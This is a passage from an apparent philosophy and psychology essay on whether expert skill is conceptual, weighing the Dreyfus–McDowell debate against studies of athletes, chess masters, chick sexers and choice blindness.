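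If her unease needs translating, she may translate it wrongly. She might conclude that she was worried about double charges, and her colleague might then prove that they cannot happen. He would have refuted the translation, but something else might have bothered her, such as the load that thousands of repeated requests would put on the system.

Some of what guides people may not be translatable at all. Taylor Carman's example is conversation, which flows because the speakers respond to nuances of tempo and mood, and sense how long to stay on a subject. As the reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out, this is a problem for McDowell even if Dreyfus is wrong about total absorption. The speakers know whom they are talking to and what about, so they are not totally absorbed. Their experience contains objects they can think about, but also a structure they find very hard to articulate.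 Carman also warns against what he calls the "Scholastic Fallacy", the assumption that unreflective experience already had the structure people find when they reflect on it.

People can criticize a response without articulating as much as this suggests. One friend may tell another afterwards, "You changed the subject too soon", and be right, although neither could say how long he should have waited. She uses ordinary concepts to criticize a response that those concepts may not have guided and do not fully describe. Similarly, the programmer may never be able to say what struck her about the patch, but her colleagues can still find out whether it is faulty.

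### What criticism needs

The main question is whether rational criticism needs content that was conceptual at the time, or only content that someone can make conceptual afterwards. McDowell's argument against the Given commits him to the first view. Otherwise, as Rouse reports his view, reflection would have to break completely with the experience. Bergamin thinks the content can become conceptual later, and Zahavi's account of reflection also allows this. Ward suggests a weaker reading of McDowell, on which an experience only has to be open to reflection, and this reading comes close to Bergamin's and Zahavi's positions.

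If McDowell is right, and the programmer's worry about double charges is a proper target for criticism, then that worry was already affecting her as she read, and her colleague's point about unique payment numbers removes the reason she actually had for her unease. If the content can instead become conceptual later, the two of them may be working out a reason together after the fact, and his point can defeat that reason without showing that it was what made her uneasy.

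To decide whether to accept the patch, we need only that the content can become conceptual afterwards. "This patch is wrong" is a judgment, whatever produced it, and facts about the patch count for or against it. McDowell's argument would undermine this only if nonconceptual content could not be right or wrong about anything, and the comparison with maps suggests that it can be.

What moved the programmer at the time matters more when the criticism is of her. Suppose the patch looked wrong to her because she distrusts all code written by AI systems, and she found the argument about double charges only later. Her colleagues might say that she rejected the patch for a bad reason. They are right only if the distrust was her reason as she read, and not just something they can now put into words. If it was only a pull she had learned to feel, they can still call her biased, but that is a different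 criticism, and it would hold even if the patch turned out to be faulty.

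## Whether thinking spoils expert performance: sport, music and chess

By the end of his exchange with McDowell, Dreyfus could no longer use Chuck Knoblauch's wild throws as evidence that absorbed action is nonconceptual. He still believed that monitoring a performance tends to make it worse. He and his brother also claimed that a chess master with almost no time to think plays nearly as well as one with plenty. Psychologists can test these claims, unlike most of what Dreyfus and McDowell disagreed about.

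### Attention to a practised movement

Sports psychologists have a standard explanation of how thinking could harm performance. A beginner holds the steps of a movement in mind and attends to them one at a time. With practice, the steps fuse into a single routine that runs without attention. If the player then attends to one of the steps, the routine breaks back into separate steps, which slows it down and creates a chance of error between each step and the next. *Documenting and analyzing pre-reflective self-consciousness underlying ongoing performance optimization in elite athletes* describes a broader view, the "principle of automaticity", according to which an expert performing well does not plan, deliberate or make any mental effort.

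Early experimenters gave players a second task to see whether it disturbed their play. In 1979 Leavitt had ice hockey players steer a puck round a line of pylons while they identified shapes on a screen. The experienced players managed both, but the novices' hockey got much worse. However, novices often look down at the puck, so perhaps they couldn't watch it and the screen at once. Beilock, Carr and colleagues avoided this problem in *When Paying Attention Becomes Counterproductive* (2002) by using sounds for the second task. They also added a condition in which players had to attend to their own movements.

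Their first experiment tested 21 students who had played golf for their high schools or had a handicap below eight. Each student putted from between 1.2 and 1.5 metres, trying to stop the ball on a square of tape. After 20 practice putts, the students took 20 more while listening to recorded tones and saying "tone" whenever they heard a particular one. They took another 20 while monitoring their swing and saying "stop" the moment the club head came to rest. Both conditions required the students to speak, so speaking could not explain a difference between them.

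On average, the golfers' balls stopped 15.1 centimetres from the target in practice, 13.7 when they listened for tones and 19.4 when they monitored their swing. The small improvement with the tones could easily be due to chance, but the decline when they monitored their swing was too large for that.

The second experiment used 20 right-footed students. Ten had played competitive football for 13 years on average, and the other ten had played for about a year. They dribbled a ball round six cones as fast as they could, using only one foot. In one condition they listened to a list of words and repeated "thorn" whenever it came up. In the other, a tone sounded from time to time, and they had to say whether the inside or the outside of the foot had just touched the ball. The average times, in seconds, were:

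| Players and foot | Practice | Attending to the foot | Listening for a word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced, right foot | 6.85 | 8.38 | 6.55 |
| Experienced, left foot | 7.93 | 7.01 | 8.21 |
| Novice, right foot | 10.26 | 8.81 | 9.70 |
| Novice, left foot | 11.02 | 9.30 | 10.47 |

When the experienced players attended to the right foot, they slowed down by about a second and a half and were barely faster than the novices. When they attended to the left foot, they sped up. The effect of attention therefore seems to depend on how well practised a movement is, even within the same player. This fits the version of the Dreyfus model on which a stage is a way of behaving, so that a player can be an expert with the right foot and less than expert with the left.

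These results support Dreyfus, but they are limited. Each football average comes from only two runs per player. The golfers also had to attend to the club head coming to rest, which is useless because the ball has already left by then. Neither experiment tested thinking about something that matters to the performance, such as the slope of the green when putting. *Online attentional-focus manipulations in a soccer-dribbling task* adds that earlier researchers had not separated the effect of where players direct their attention from the effects of instruction type and skill level.

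### Later evidence on attention

Later experiments on putting, dribbling and baseball batting had similar results. Most of the wider research instead compares an *internal* focus on one's own body with an *external* focus on the effect of the movement. Seven meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, concluded that an external focus is better. In the most comprehensive, by Chua and colleagues, the average benefit for immediate performance was 0.26 standard deviations, which is small but could matter in competition.

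McKay, Corson and colleagues, in *Reporting bias, not external Focus*, re-analysed the same data and found signs of publication bias, meaning favourable results had been more likely to be published. When they corrected for it, the benefit for performance shrank to 0.01 standard deviations. They calculated that the data were nearly six times as likely if there was no average effect as if there was one. They also found that results varied widely between studies, for reasons nobody yet knows.

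Whether an external focus helps performance is still disputed. Zeng, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Beyond the pooled mean*, examined 200 results and concluded that some advantage remains after a standard correction for publication bias. But they also report that every prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new setting is likely to fall, includes zero. *The farther, the better* pools eleven studies and finds that attending to a distant effect beats attending to the body by 0.59 standard deviations (uncertainty range 0.14 to 1.05). *Effects of Psychological Interventions to Enhance Athletic Performance* reports no significant difference between the two kinds of focus in athletes, but it had only four studies on the question.

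This research has limited bearing on Dreyfus's view because someone with an external focus is still attending to the performance. Even a large advantage for external focus would not show that experts do best when they don't monitor what they are doing. The line between internal and external focus is also unclear. Beilock and colleagues likened their skill-focused condition to an internal focus, but their golfers were monitoring the club, which McKay and colleagues give as an example of an external focus.

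Small studies in this field also warrant caution more generally. Murphy, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the Replicability of Sports and Exercise Science Research*, analysed 25 attempts to repeat published studies, and only seven fully confirmed the original result. It is still plausible that monitoring a well-practised movement step by step can spoil it, since several experiments agree and the mechanism makes sense. The size of the effect is much less certain, as is whether it occurs in people at the top of their field.

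### Dancers, musicians and the control of strategy

In *Thought in Action* (2016), Barbara Montero rejects the principle of automaticity. She argues that experts performing at their best often plan, monitor and consciously control what they do. Ballet dancers, for example, spend years attending to how their movements feel, and she reports that this attention continues on stage. On this view, the students in the golf experiment may have putted badly because monitoring the follow-through was new to them. A dancer who has always rehearsed with attention to her arms might dance worse if she stopped.

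Montero contrasts professional performers with people using everyday skills. Someone who ties her shoes without thinking has no interest in tying them better, but a dancer never stops trying to improve. Rousse and Dreyfus reject the contrast. They think experience in either kind of skill produces an intuitive familiarity that guides people through typical situations.

The dancers' reports have the same weakness as the batsmen's belief that they keep their eye on the ball. A dancer can truthfully say that she was attending to her arm, but her arm may have moved just as well if she had not been. If the reports are honest, they do show that conscious attention and excellent performance can occur together, which refutes the view that such attention always ruins performance.

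The philosopher Simon Høffding interviewed the members of the Danish String Quartet at length, and in *A Phenomenology of Musical Absorption* (2018) he distinguishes several states they described. Sometimes they thought about the music as they played. At other times they kept playing while their minds wandered to unrelated matters, and on rare occasions they were so absorbed that they could hardly remember the performance. Dreyfus could cite the last state and Montero the first. But if four musicians who play the same pieces together experience all of these states, there is probably no single state that expert performers are in.

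Wayne Christensen, John Sutton and Doris McIlwain offer a way to accept both the experiments and the dancers' reports. In their 2016 account of *meshed control*, conscious thought typically handles strategy and changes in the situation, while automatic processes carry out most of the movement. A driver approaching a complicated junction thinks harder about the traffic, but not about her feet. If their account is right, the golfers did badly because they attended to a part of the task that goes better without attention, and we can conclude little from the result about strategic thinking.

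Five years earlier, the same three researchers and a colleague had described the kind of case they had in mind in *Applying Intelligence to the Reflexes* (Sutton, McIlwain and colleagues 2011). A cricketer has less than half a second to hit a ball travelling at 140 kilometres an hour. He sends it through a narrow gap between the fielders, drawing on his experience of this bowler and his awareness of the state of the match. They think a stroke can be as fast as a reflex and still require some form of mindedness, although the batsman neither deliberates nor issues instructions to his body. They also quote Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi, the psychologist known for his work on flow, who thought it often involves complex mental operations that take a few seconds, or perhaps only a fraction of a second.

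Memory research supports the same conclusion. In an earlier study, Beilock and Carr found that college golfers remembered less than novices about the mechanics of their putts, as Dreyfus would expect. But the golfers remembered more about higher-level aspects of what they had done.

The distinction matters for the programmer who thinks the AI system's patch is wrong. Nothing in the golf and football experiments suggests that thinking harder about how card payments work would make her judgment worse. Her situation would resemble the golfers' only if she started monitoring how her eyes moved down the screen.

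### What Rousse and Dreyfus answer

Rousse and Dreyfus deny that strategy needs conscious control. They imagine a baseball outfielder who sees a ball as one to catch. If it carries further than he expected and he can't reach it, other things stand out at once, such as the outfield wall, the runners on base and how fast the batter runs. He then acts differently without deciding to change his goal. They call this *reflexive reorientation* and compare it to a predator switching from chasing its prey to blocking the escape route.

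A predator can switch strategies without deliberating, so a sudden change of plan is not by itself evidence of conscious thought. But the outfielder may know that the batter is fast only because a coach told him before the game, and a predator cannot learn about its prey that way. Even if the outfielder switches without deliberating, he is guided partly by something he could state and give as a reason, which is closer to McDowell's view than to Dreyfus's.

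Rousse and Dreyfus answer Montero and Høffding as they answered Gobet, by saying that experts act without making decisions only when things are going normally. A musician used to small clubs, for example, may have to think on a large stage, and adopt the maxim of stepping away from the amplifier when it starts to howl. Rousse and Dreyfus also allow that experts can reflect on an intuition when there is time, so they can accept much of what dancers and musicians report.

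The condition risks making the claim impossible to test. If researchers take an expert's deliberation to show that the situation was not normal, no amount of deliberation could count against the claim. They need to identify normal situations another way, for instance by asking players in advance which ones they find familiar. The condition may also seldom hold in chess. Rousse and Dreyfus themselves say that there are so many possible positions that few will be exactly the kind for which past experience dictates a move.

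### The argument from speed

Chess separates thinking about a task from thinking about one's body, since nobody worries that a grandmaster will drop the bishop. It would seem to be an awkward example for Dreyfus, because tournament players obviously spend hours analysing positions. He accepted this, but held that the analysis depends on an intuitive grasp of the position that is not itself a piece of reasoning. The main support for this view is an argument from speed:

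1. Excellent players can make a move every five or ten seconds without playing much worse.
2. At that speed they have almost no time to analyse the position or compare moves.
3. Their skill therefore depends almost entirely on intuition.
4. Intuition of this kind involves no concepts.

Stuart Dreyfus gives the first three steps in his 2004 summary of the stage model, and the fourth comes from Hubert's case against McDowell. The brothers' experiment with Julio Kaplan, an international master, was meant to support the second step. Kaplan played at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master while adding up numbers that someone read out at about one a second. The sums were meant to occupy any remaining capacity for analysis. Over a series of games he "more than held his own". Stuart Dreyfus compares him to a politician in a receiving line, who could presumably add numbers and still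 recognize thousands of faces.

This is a clever idea for an experiment, but as reported it is closer to an anecdote. It tested one player, and Stuart Dreyfus does not say how many games Kaplan played, what the scores were or whether the sums were right. Above all, there is no comparison with Kaplan's results against the same opponent without the sums. Kaplan was the stronger player, so he could have played considerably worse than usual and still won overall. His opponent also had to move quickly, so the games did not test Kaplan against someone who had time to find his mistakes.

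Adding numbers also may not prevent a player from analysing. Adding spoken numbers mostly requires keeping a running total in mind, whereas thinking ahead in chess requires picturing pieces on squares. In a study by Saariluoma and Kalakoski, players got worse at chess when they had to count the corners of imagined block letters, a task that competes for visual imagery. A better version of the Kaplan experiment would use a task like that, with many players and ordinary fast games for comparison.

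### Kasparov's simultaneous games

The best-known evidence for the first step comes from Gobet and Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence and the psychology of chess. In *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* (1996), they examined games in which Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, played about half a dozen grandmasters at once. He had much less time for each move than in a tournament, and his results corresponded to a rating of 2,646, compared with his usual 2,750. Gobet and Simon considered this drop slight and argued that recognizing patterns contributes more to a grandmaster's skill than looking ahead.

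Van Harreveld and colleagues called the same drop significant, noting that it would have moved the world's best player to about sixtieth place. Montero and the chess player Cory Evans described it in terms of income, estimating that in 2011 a player rated 2,650 might earn about $40,000 a year from chess, while one rated 2,750 could easily earn more than $200,000.

Under the rating system, a player rated *d* points above her opponent has an expected score per game of 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. For the 104 points that Kasparov lost, this is about 0.65, so at his tournament strength he would be expected to score about 65 points in 100 games against a player as strong as he was in the simultaneous games.

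The drop is small if we want to explain what separates grandmasters from ordinary players, and here Gobet and Simon have a point. Kasparov in a hurry kept more than nine-tenths of his advantage over a club player rated 1,600. But the drop is large if we want to know whether thinking improves an expert's play. Rousse and Dreyfus say that a grandmaster can play at five to ten seconds a move without "noticeable degradation", but it is hard to see how a fall to sixtieth place could go unnoticed.

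### What extra time buys

Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst used a chess program to look for mistakes in grandmasters' games. They found that the players made more mistakes in rapid games than in slow ones, and concluded that looking ahead matters more than Gobet and Simon had claimed. Gobet (2003) replied in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess* that the results were not clear-cut and could also support the predominance of pattern recognition. Each view has some support, since grandmasters benefit from extra time but still play rapid games at a level that weaker players could not reach even with all day to think.

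In *The effects of time pressure on chess skill* (2007), van Harreveld and colleagues found that the difference in skill between two players predicted the result less well as time limits became tighter. They studied games from an internet chess server and world championship matches to test whether strong players rely more than weak ones on fast processes. If they did, their advantage should grow when time is short. The researchers concluded that slow thinking matters at least as much to strong players as to weak ones.

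Another possible explanation is that fast chess is more random. Strong players in a hurry sometimes overlook a piece or run out of time in a winning position, and such accidents would make results harder to predict even if skill consisted entirely of fast recognition. But the study still counts against the claim that masters keep their full advantage under time pressure.

Jerad Moxley and colleagues (2012) tested the benefit of deliberation more directly. They asked players to think aloud about tactical problems that had a clear best move, and used a chess program to compare the first move each player mentioned with their final choice. Both experts and weaker players chose better moves after thinking, whether the problem was easy or hard. This result challenges the Dreyfus brothers' view, on which an expert facing an easy problem should already have seen what to do. They could reply that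 a tactical puzzle is not a normal situation, since a player who knows it is a puzzle expects to find something hidden in it.

The second step of the argument from speed, that fast players have no time to analyse, is also doubtful. Montero (2019), in *Chess and the conscious mind*, argues that players deliberate consciously even in games that allow each of them one minute in total. She relies on two small studies of her own and on what players say about such games, and she cites work by Chang and Lane suggesting that speed chess and simultaneous exhibitions leave time for calculation. A 40-move game at this pace allows each player an average of 1.5 seconds a move, but a player can get through a familiar opening quickly, save several seconds for an important move, and think during her opponent's turns.

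Montero argues against both Dreyfus and McDowell, who agreed that players at top speed act without deliberating. If she is right, the absorbed chess master was a poor example for both of them. This weakens McDowell's position less, because he holds that concepts are at work whether or not the player deliberates.

Players also choose different openings in fast chess than in slow chess. Montero and Evans point out that nearly every opening in the 2010 world championship match was one that experts regard as thoroughly sound. In lightning games, strong players often try dubious openings such as the Albin Counter-Gambit, plausibly because a bad opening works well against an opponent who has no time to refute it. If so, a master playing at speed is partly exploiting her opponent's lack of time to analyse, and we cannot assume that she is playing just as she does in a tournament, only without the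 thinking.

### Whether chess intuition is rational throughout

Montero and Evans argue that chess experts deliberate and that even their intuitive play is rational. According to Gobet, they mean that a player can justify the actions that come to her intuitively. Suppose a master sees at once that she should bring her knight back from the edge of the board. She may not reason her way to the move, but she knows that a knight can reach fewer squares from the edge. It can reach eight from the middle of the board but only two from a corner.

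Most players learn such principles explicitly, and Montero and Evans doubt that experts stop using them. They give the example of a rule of play that Kaplan taught another player, Larry Evans, while training him for international competition in the 1970s. Larry Evans still remembered the rule more than thirty years later. Montero and Evans accept that a few very young players, who have learned mostly from computers, may never have needed the rules.

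Dreyfus also argues from the kind of people who become great players, quoting his brother, a former captain of the Harvard chess team, as saying that the world's best players are as likely to be truck drivers as mathematicians. Montero and Evans reply that this is true only because the best players are chess professionals, and so are neither. Many of the grandmasters in de Groot's data who had other careers had gone into mathematical work.

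The two disagree on some points. Evans, an expert at lightning chess, thinks a player with half a second left might still be deliberating extremely quickly, or playing a move planned earlier. But they agree that even if some moves involve no thought, these are not typical of expert chess.

Montero and Evans make a good case that intuitive moves are open to rational assessment. A player who can explain what is wrong with a knight on the edge of the board can also recognize an exception when someone points it out. But a master's knowledge of this principle does not show that she was using it when the move occurred to her, since a move can be justifiable even if the justification did not help produce it. This is the difference between Rouse's two senses of "conceptual", and Dreyfus's claim was about what produces the move.

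### Stored patterns and search

Gobet thinks that both sides go too far. In *Concepts without intuition lose the game* (2011), his commentary on Montero and Evans, he argues that chess expertise combines intuition with deliberate search, and that perception guides both. He adds that both sides ignore emotions. That is unfair to the Dreyfus brothers, who made elation and remorse central to their account of how people become experts.

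His own account, *template theory*, extends the idea of chunks, which in chess are familiar groups of pieces. A chunk that a player meets often enough in slightly different forms can develop into a template, a larger pattern with a fixed core and slots for the details that vary. For example, a template might contain the usual pawn arrangement after a particular opening and a slot for the bishop's position. Gobet and Chassy argue in *Expertise and intuition* (2008) that this explains why intuition is fast and feels like perception. It can also explain how a master grasps a position as a whole, an ability that the Dreyfus brothers had emphasized and thought such theories could not explain.

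Templates also help players look ahead. *A pattern-recognition theory of search in expert problem solving* describes three ways they may do this. The player can quickly commit what she finds to long-term memory. She can think of one type of position leading to another without working through every move between them. And when her mental picture of the board starts to fade, the template can fill in some of what she has lost. On this theory, a player who recognizes more patterns should also search more effectively.

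The evidence fits this fairly well. Earlier researchers had found that strong players do not look much further ahead than weaker ones. When Gobet and Campitelli gave players more complex positions, the stronger players searched deeper and faster, and some of the figures for strong masters were ten times those in previous studies. When they had at most ten seconds to decide, the same players also behaved as theories of pattern recognition predict. *Searching for answers* (Gobet and Waters, 2023) discusses an experiment by van Opheusden and colleagues with a simple board game that nobody had played before. Players looked further ahead as they got better at it, the opposite of what we would expect if analysis gave way to intuition.

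Stuart Dreyfus objects that brain research has not shown that experts retrieve chunks from memory. The imaging study he discusses does not show this, but Gobet's case rests mainly on what players remember, where they look and which moves they choose. Template theory is the best-supported of these accounts as an explanation of how skilled players find good moves.

Gobet's theory leaves open whether templates are conceptual. Some correspond to patterns that players name and argue about, such as an isolated queen's pawn, and a player can use these in judgments. Others may be patterns that only a psychologist could identify, by studying which positions a player remembers well. The theory does not need to distinguish between the two kinds, but the distinction matters to the dispute between Dreyfus and McDowell, who disagree about whether expert coping is conceptual.

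### What these experiments can decide

Experiments can show whether monitoring a movement harms it, whether chess masters choose better moves when they have more time, and whether they look ahead in familiar positions. On the evidence so far, the Dreyfus brothers were probably right that attention can disrupt a well-practised movement, and wrong to suggest that taking away a master's thinking time makes little difference.

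Evidence that experts deliberate does not show that their fast responses are conceptual. De Groot found that even grandmasters seldom consider more than a hundred continuations before choosing a move, a tiny fraction of those available. Something other than deliberation has to select the moves they deliberate about, and Dreyfus could say that nonconceptual intuition does this. Moxley's players may have improved on their first ideas by reasoning, but his results do not show where those ideas came from.

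The speed of a response does not show that it is free of concepts either. A fluent reader takes in a headline in well under a second, and she uses concepts to do so. The fourth step of the argument from speed therefore does not follow from the other three.

A more relevant experiment would change what a player knows without changing the board. Three-check chess is a variant in which a player can also win by giving check three times. Suppose a master who has never played it learns the rule just before a fast game and has to keep a demanding image in mind as she plays. If her quick moves immediately suited the new rule, her understanding of the game would seem to be affecting what she sees on the board, much as McDowell thinks. If she kept seeing the old moves and had to stop and correct herself each time, that would suggest her intuition responds to patterns she has practised rather than to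 what she knows about the game, which is closer to Dreyfus's view.

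## Whether the reasons experts give are the reasons they acted on

If you ask a chess master after a fast game why she moved her knight, she will usually have an answer. McDowell takes this as a sign that she knew what she was doing while absorbed. Dreyfus thinks she works the answer out afterwards, in good faith, from what she knows about chess. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Dreyfus holds that the sensitivities that guided her were never in a form she could grasp in thought, so she cannot describe them accurately later.

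McDowell and Dreyfus tend to have different kinds of reason in mind. A *thin* reason gives only the purpose of an action. Chuck Knoblauch threw to first base to get a runner out, but every infielder could give that reason for every such throw, and it doesn't explain why he threw when he did or as hard as he did. A *pointing* reason picks something out without describing it, as when a programmer points to the line that resends the payment request and says, "Because of this, here." A *detailed* reason describes what matters about the thing in terms that someone else could apply to another case, such as "This line resends the request without checking whether the first one went through."

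McDowell's position is easy to defend for thin reasons, which the reviewer calls "banal". Dreyfus's doubts are most plausible for detailed reasons, which are also the kind people most want from an expert.

### Asking experts for their rules

In the 1970s and 1980s, some computer scientists needed detailed reasons from experts because they were building expert systems, programs that reach conclusions by applying a specialist's rules. Edward Feigenbaum, whose program DENDRAL worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory data, thought that experts differ from beginners mainly because they have built up rules of thumb. On this view, an engineer should be able to interview experts, write down their rules and put them into a computer.

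Dreyfus and Dreyfus, in *From Socrates to Expert Systems*, compare Feigenbaum's interviews with experts to one of Plato's dialogues. Socrates asks Euthyphro, a religious prophet, for a standard by which to recognize pious acts. Euthyphro gives examples but cannot supply the rule behind them. Similarly, when Feigenbaum suggested a rule, his experts would agree with it and then add that anyone who sees enough patients, or enough rocks, finds that it isn't true after all. Feigenbaum complained that knowledge then "threatens to become ten thousand special cases".

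Plato thought that experts in subjects such as morality and mathematics had learned the principles in another life and forgotten them. Feigenbaum thought that practice "compiles" rules, so that they keep working without attention, as when people tie their shoes. The Dreyfus brothers think there are no hidden rules to recover, because the expert distinguishes thousands of special cases. In their view, a knowledge engineer who insists on a rule, believing that the expert still uses rules she has forgotten, only makes her go back to the ones she learned in school and no longer uses.

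As evidence, the brothers point out that programs built this way became competent but never matched the experts. Arthur Samuel began writing a checkers program in 1947, using rules he had collected from masters. The program once beat a state champion, who then defeated it in six games by mail. After 35 years of work, Samuel said it could beat any amateur and give better players a good contest. He concluded that the masters did not know enough about their own thinking.

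This evidence is weak, because a program with an incomplete list of rules would play badly whether or not masters follow rules. Computers also later caught up with the masters. In 1997 the chess computer Deep Blue beat Kasparov, largely by searching enormous numbers of positions, and its victory revealed little about how he chose his moves.

The claim that experts go back to rules they learned in school is easier to check. If it is right, any rule an interviewer gets from an expert should be one that beginners learn.

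### A rule that chick sexers had not learned

Egg producers want to separate male chicks from females within hours of hatching so they don't waste feed on the males. A professional sexer opens the chick's vent with gentle pressure and looks at a bump the size of a pinhead for about half a second. Horsey (2002) reports in *The art of chicken sexing* that sexers often say they have no idea how they decide. One told a colleague, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel."

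For *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) watched and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years. They gave him pictures and asked him to circle the part that mattered, which amounts to asking for a pointing reason. When they compared the circled areas, they saw that the bump bulged outwards in males and was flat or concave in females. They showed Carlson a sketch of the difference, and he agreed that it was the right thing to look for.

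They then tested the rule on students and faculty members who knew nothing about chicks. Everyone judged 18 pictures, half of them of males. Half of the people spent about a minute reading where to look and what shape to look for, and then everyone judged the pictures again in a different order. Five professionals also judged them. The average scores were:

| Group | First attempt | Second attempt |
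|---|---|---|
| Novices who read the rule | 60.5% | 84% |
| Novices who did not | 59.0% | 54.1% |
| Professionals | 72% | not tested |

After reading the rule, the novices also tended to miss the same pictures as the professionals. The correlation between the two groups' scores across pictures rose from 0.21 before the instruction to 0.82 after it. This suggests that the professionals were relying on something close to the shape of the bump, although people using different methods could also misjudge the same unclear pictures.

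None of the professionals could remember seeing a simple diagram of this kind in training, where they had learned by sexing live birds while experts checked their work. Carlson was therefore probably not repeating a rule he had been taught, and Biederman and Shiffrar found the rule by studying what he pointed at rather than by pressing him to state it. Some sexers had almost put the rule into words, describing males as "round" and females as "pointy". The Dreyfus brothers are wrong if they mean that questioning an expert can only elicit a beginner's rules.

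The novices had not become experts, however. The pictures included many rare and difficult types, and the novices could not vary the pressure to make the shape clearer, as a sexer can with a live chick. Professionals are right more than 98% of the time at work. Biederman and Shiffrar did not expect their novices to match this, partly because handling the chicks is a separate skill.

The professionals' account of their training also supports the Dreyfus brothers to some extent. They estimated that it took them 2.4 months on average to reach 95% accuracy, but 3.3 years to reach their best. Several said they needed the extra time to learn all the "types". One sexer thought there were 45 types of each sex, while another had heard there were over a thousand. One simple rule seems to cover most chicks, with a long list of special cases for the rest.

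Horsey adds a reason not to take the sexers' own descriptions at face value. A chick may look male as a whole even if the sexer is using its separate features. Readers also feel that they recognize words as wholes. But when Van Orden asked people whether a word named a flower and then showed them "rows", which sounds like "rose", they often said yes. They must have been turning the letters into sounds without noticing.

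### How accurately people explain their choices

Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) reports the best-known evidence that people reconstruct their reasons. The researchers set out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it could have had an effect, nearly everyone denied it.

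In another experiment, 81 students memorized pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name things, such as a detergent. Memorizing the pairs doubled the frequency of the answers they were meant to prompt, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. When asked why they had said "Tide", students mentioned that it was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. They almost never mentioned the word pairs, although they could remember nearly all of them.

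Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by inferring what would plausibly cause such a choice, not by observing the actual cause. One piece of evidence is that people who had only read about an experiment guessed much the same causes as participants reported. On this view, explanations can be correct only when the plausible cause happens to be the real one.

They acknowledged that they had deliberately looked for situations in which people would be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, argued that the review of earlier research was selective, and that the results do not hold up once we allow for people responding to what they think the experimenter wants.

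In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to identify individual people giving reasons that could not be true. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. In three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed 13% of the swaps at once, and no more than 26% when the researchers included what people said afterwards. Independent raters found the reasons just as detailed, emotional and certain for swapped faces as for real choices. Some people mentioned a feature that only the swapped face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde.

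In other experiments, people also missed many swaps. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, 60 people detected about 34% of swaps between neutral faces and 18% of swaps between sad ones. *Choice Blindness* (2006), a doctoral thesis, extends the method to taste and smell, where people detected no more than a third of swaps.

But people may notice a swap and say nothing. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews after the 2005 experiment had ruled this out. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, adolescents reported only about a tenth of the swaps at the time and more than half later.

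Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) made a much stronger case for this in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*. They had 41 people choose between photographs on a computer, and swapped the photographs eight times for each person. People reported 56.4% of the swaps as they happened. The total rose to 92.1% with the swaps they identified afterwards, when the researchers revealed the trick and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs. Their pupils also widened at swaps they did not report at the time. Ten people never objected during the experiment, but nine of them said they had thought the swaps were part of it.

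This casts doubt on the idea that people are generally blind to what they have chosen. It does not show that the people in the 2005 experiment had noticed, because Grassi and colleagues used no card trick and gave people five seconds to look at each picture before explaining their choice. But eight of the ten people who never objected said that they had given reasons for choosing the picture on the screen even though they had noticed the changes. Fluent and detailed reasons are therefore poor evidence that a person chose for those reasons.

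The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. People made 100 choices between pairs of homes or films, each described by nine attributes, such as kitchen quality or nearby traffic. They then said how much each attribute had mattered, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best fitted their choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two experiments with homes, and 0.57 with films. Before seeing the results, 147 decision scientists had predicted a correlation of 0.44.

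People could have worked out their weights by looking back over their choices. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed the choices to other people and paid them for accuracy. These observers did clearly worse, so the choosers seem to have known something that their choices did not reveal. The choosers knew less about how they had combined the attributes. Only 35% to 47% correctly identified which shortcuts they had used, if any, though 17% would be expected by chance.

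These results conflict less than they seem to. The home-hunters saw the relevant factors described in words and knew from the start to pay attention to how they chose. The shoppers were influenced by something that hardly anyone would think of. An absorbed expert is probably more like the shoppers when she relies on a cue that nobody has named, and more like the home-hunters when she relies on something that people in her field discuss.

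The cricket batsmen who wrongly believe that they keep their eye on the ball fit this pattern. A familiar piece of advice seems to have shaped what they think they do. But their mistake is about how they hit the ball, so it gives us no reason to doubt a batsman who says he aimed between two fielders because he saw a gap there.

Asking for reasons can also change a judgment. Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students rank jams and compared their rankings with those of professional tasters. Students who had to explain their preferences agreed less with the professionals than students who gave no reasons did. Professional tasters may be immune to this effect because they have practised describing flavours, but the experiment tested only students and so does not show that training protects anyone.

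### What "why?" asks for

The psychologists treat an explanation as a report of what caused a choice. Elizabeth Anscombe thought that someone who asks "why?" often wants to know the reason *for which* a person acted, rather than a cause. Suppose someone knocks a cup off a table and says she jumped because she thought she saw a face at the window. She has named a cause, but she had no reason for knocking the cup over. When Knoblauch says that he threw to get the runner out, he is saying what the throw was for. He can say this without having observed his own mental processes, so evidence that people are bad at observing them does not count against his explanation.

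On this view, it is unsurprising that the shoppers did not mention position, since it was never anyone's reason for choosing a pair of stockings. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the related argument that sceptics about introspection confuse the psychological causes of a decision with the decision process itself.

Anscombe's reply works well for thin reasons. We can also check such a reason without introspection, by asking whether the person would have acted differently if the aim had no longer applied. If the runner had already been out, Knoblauch would presumably have held the ball.

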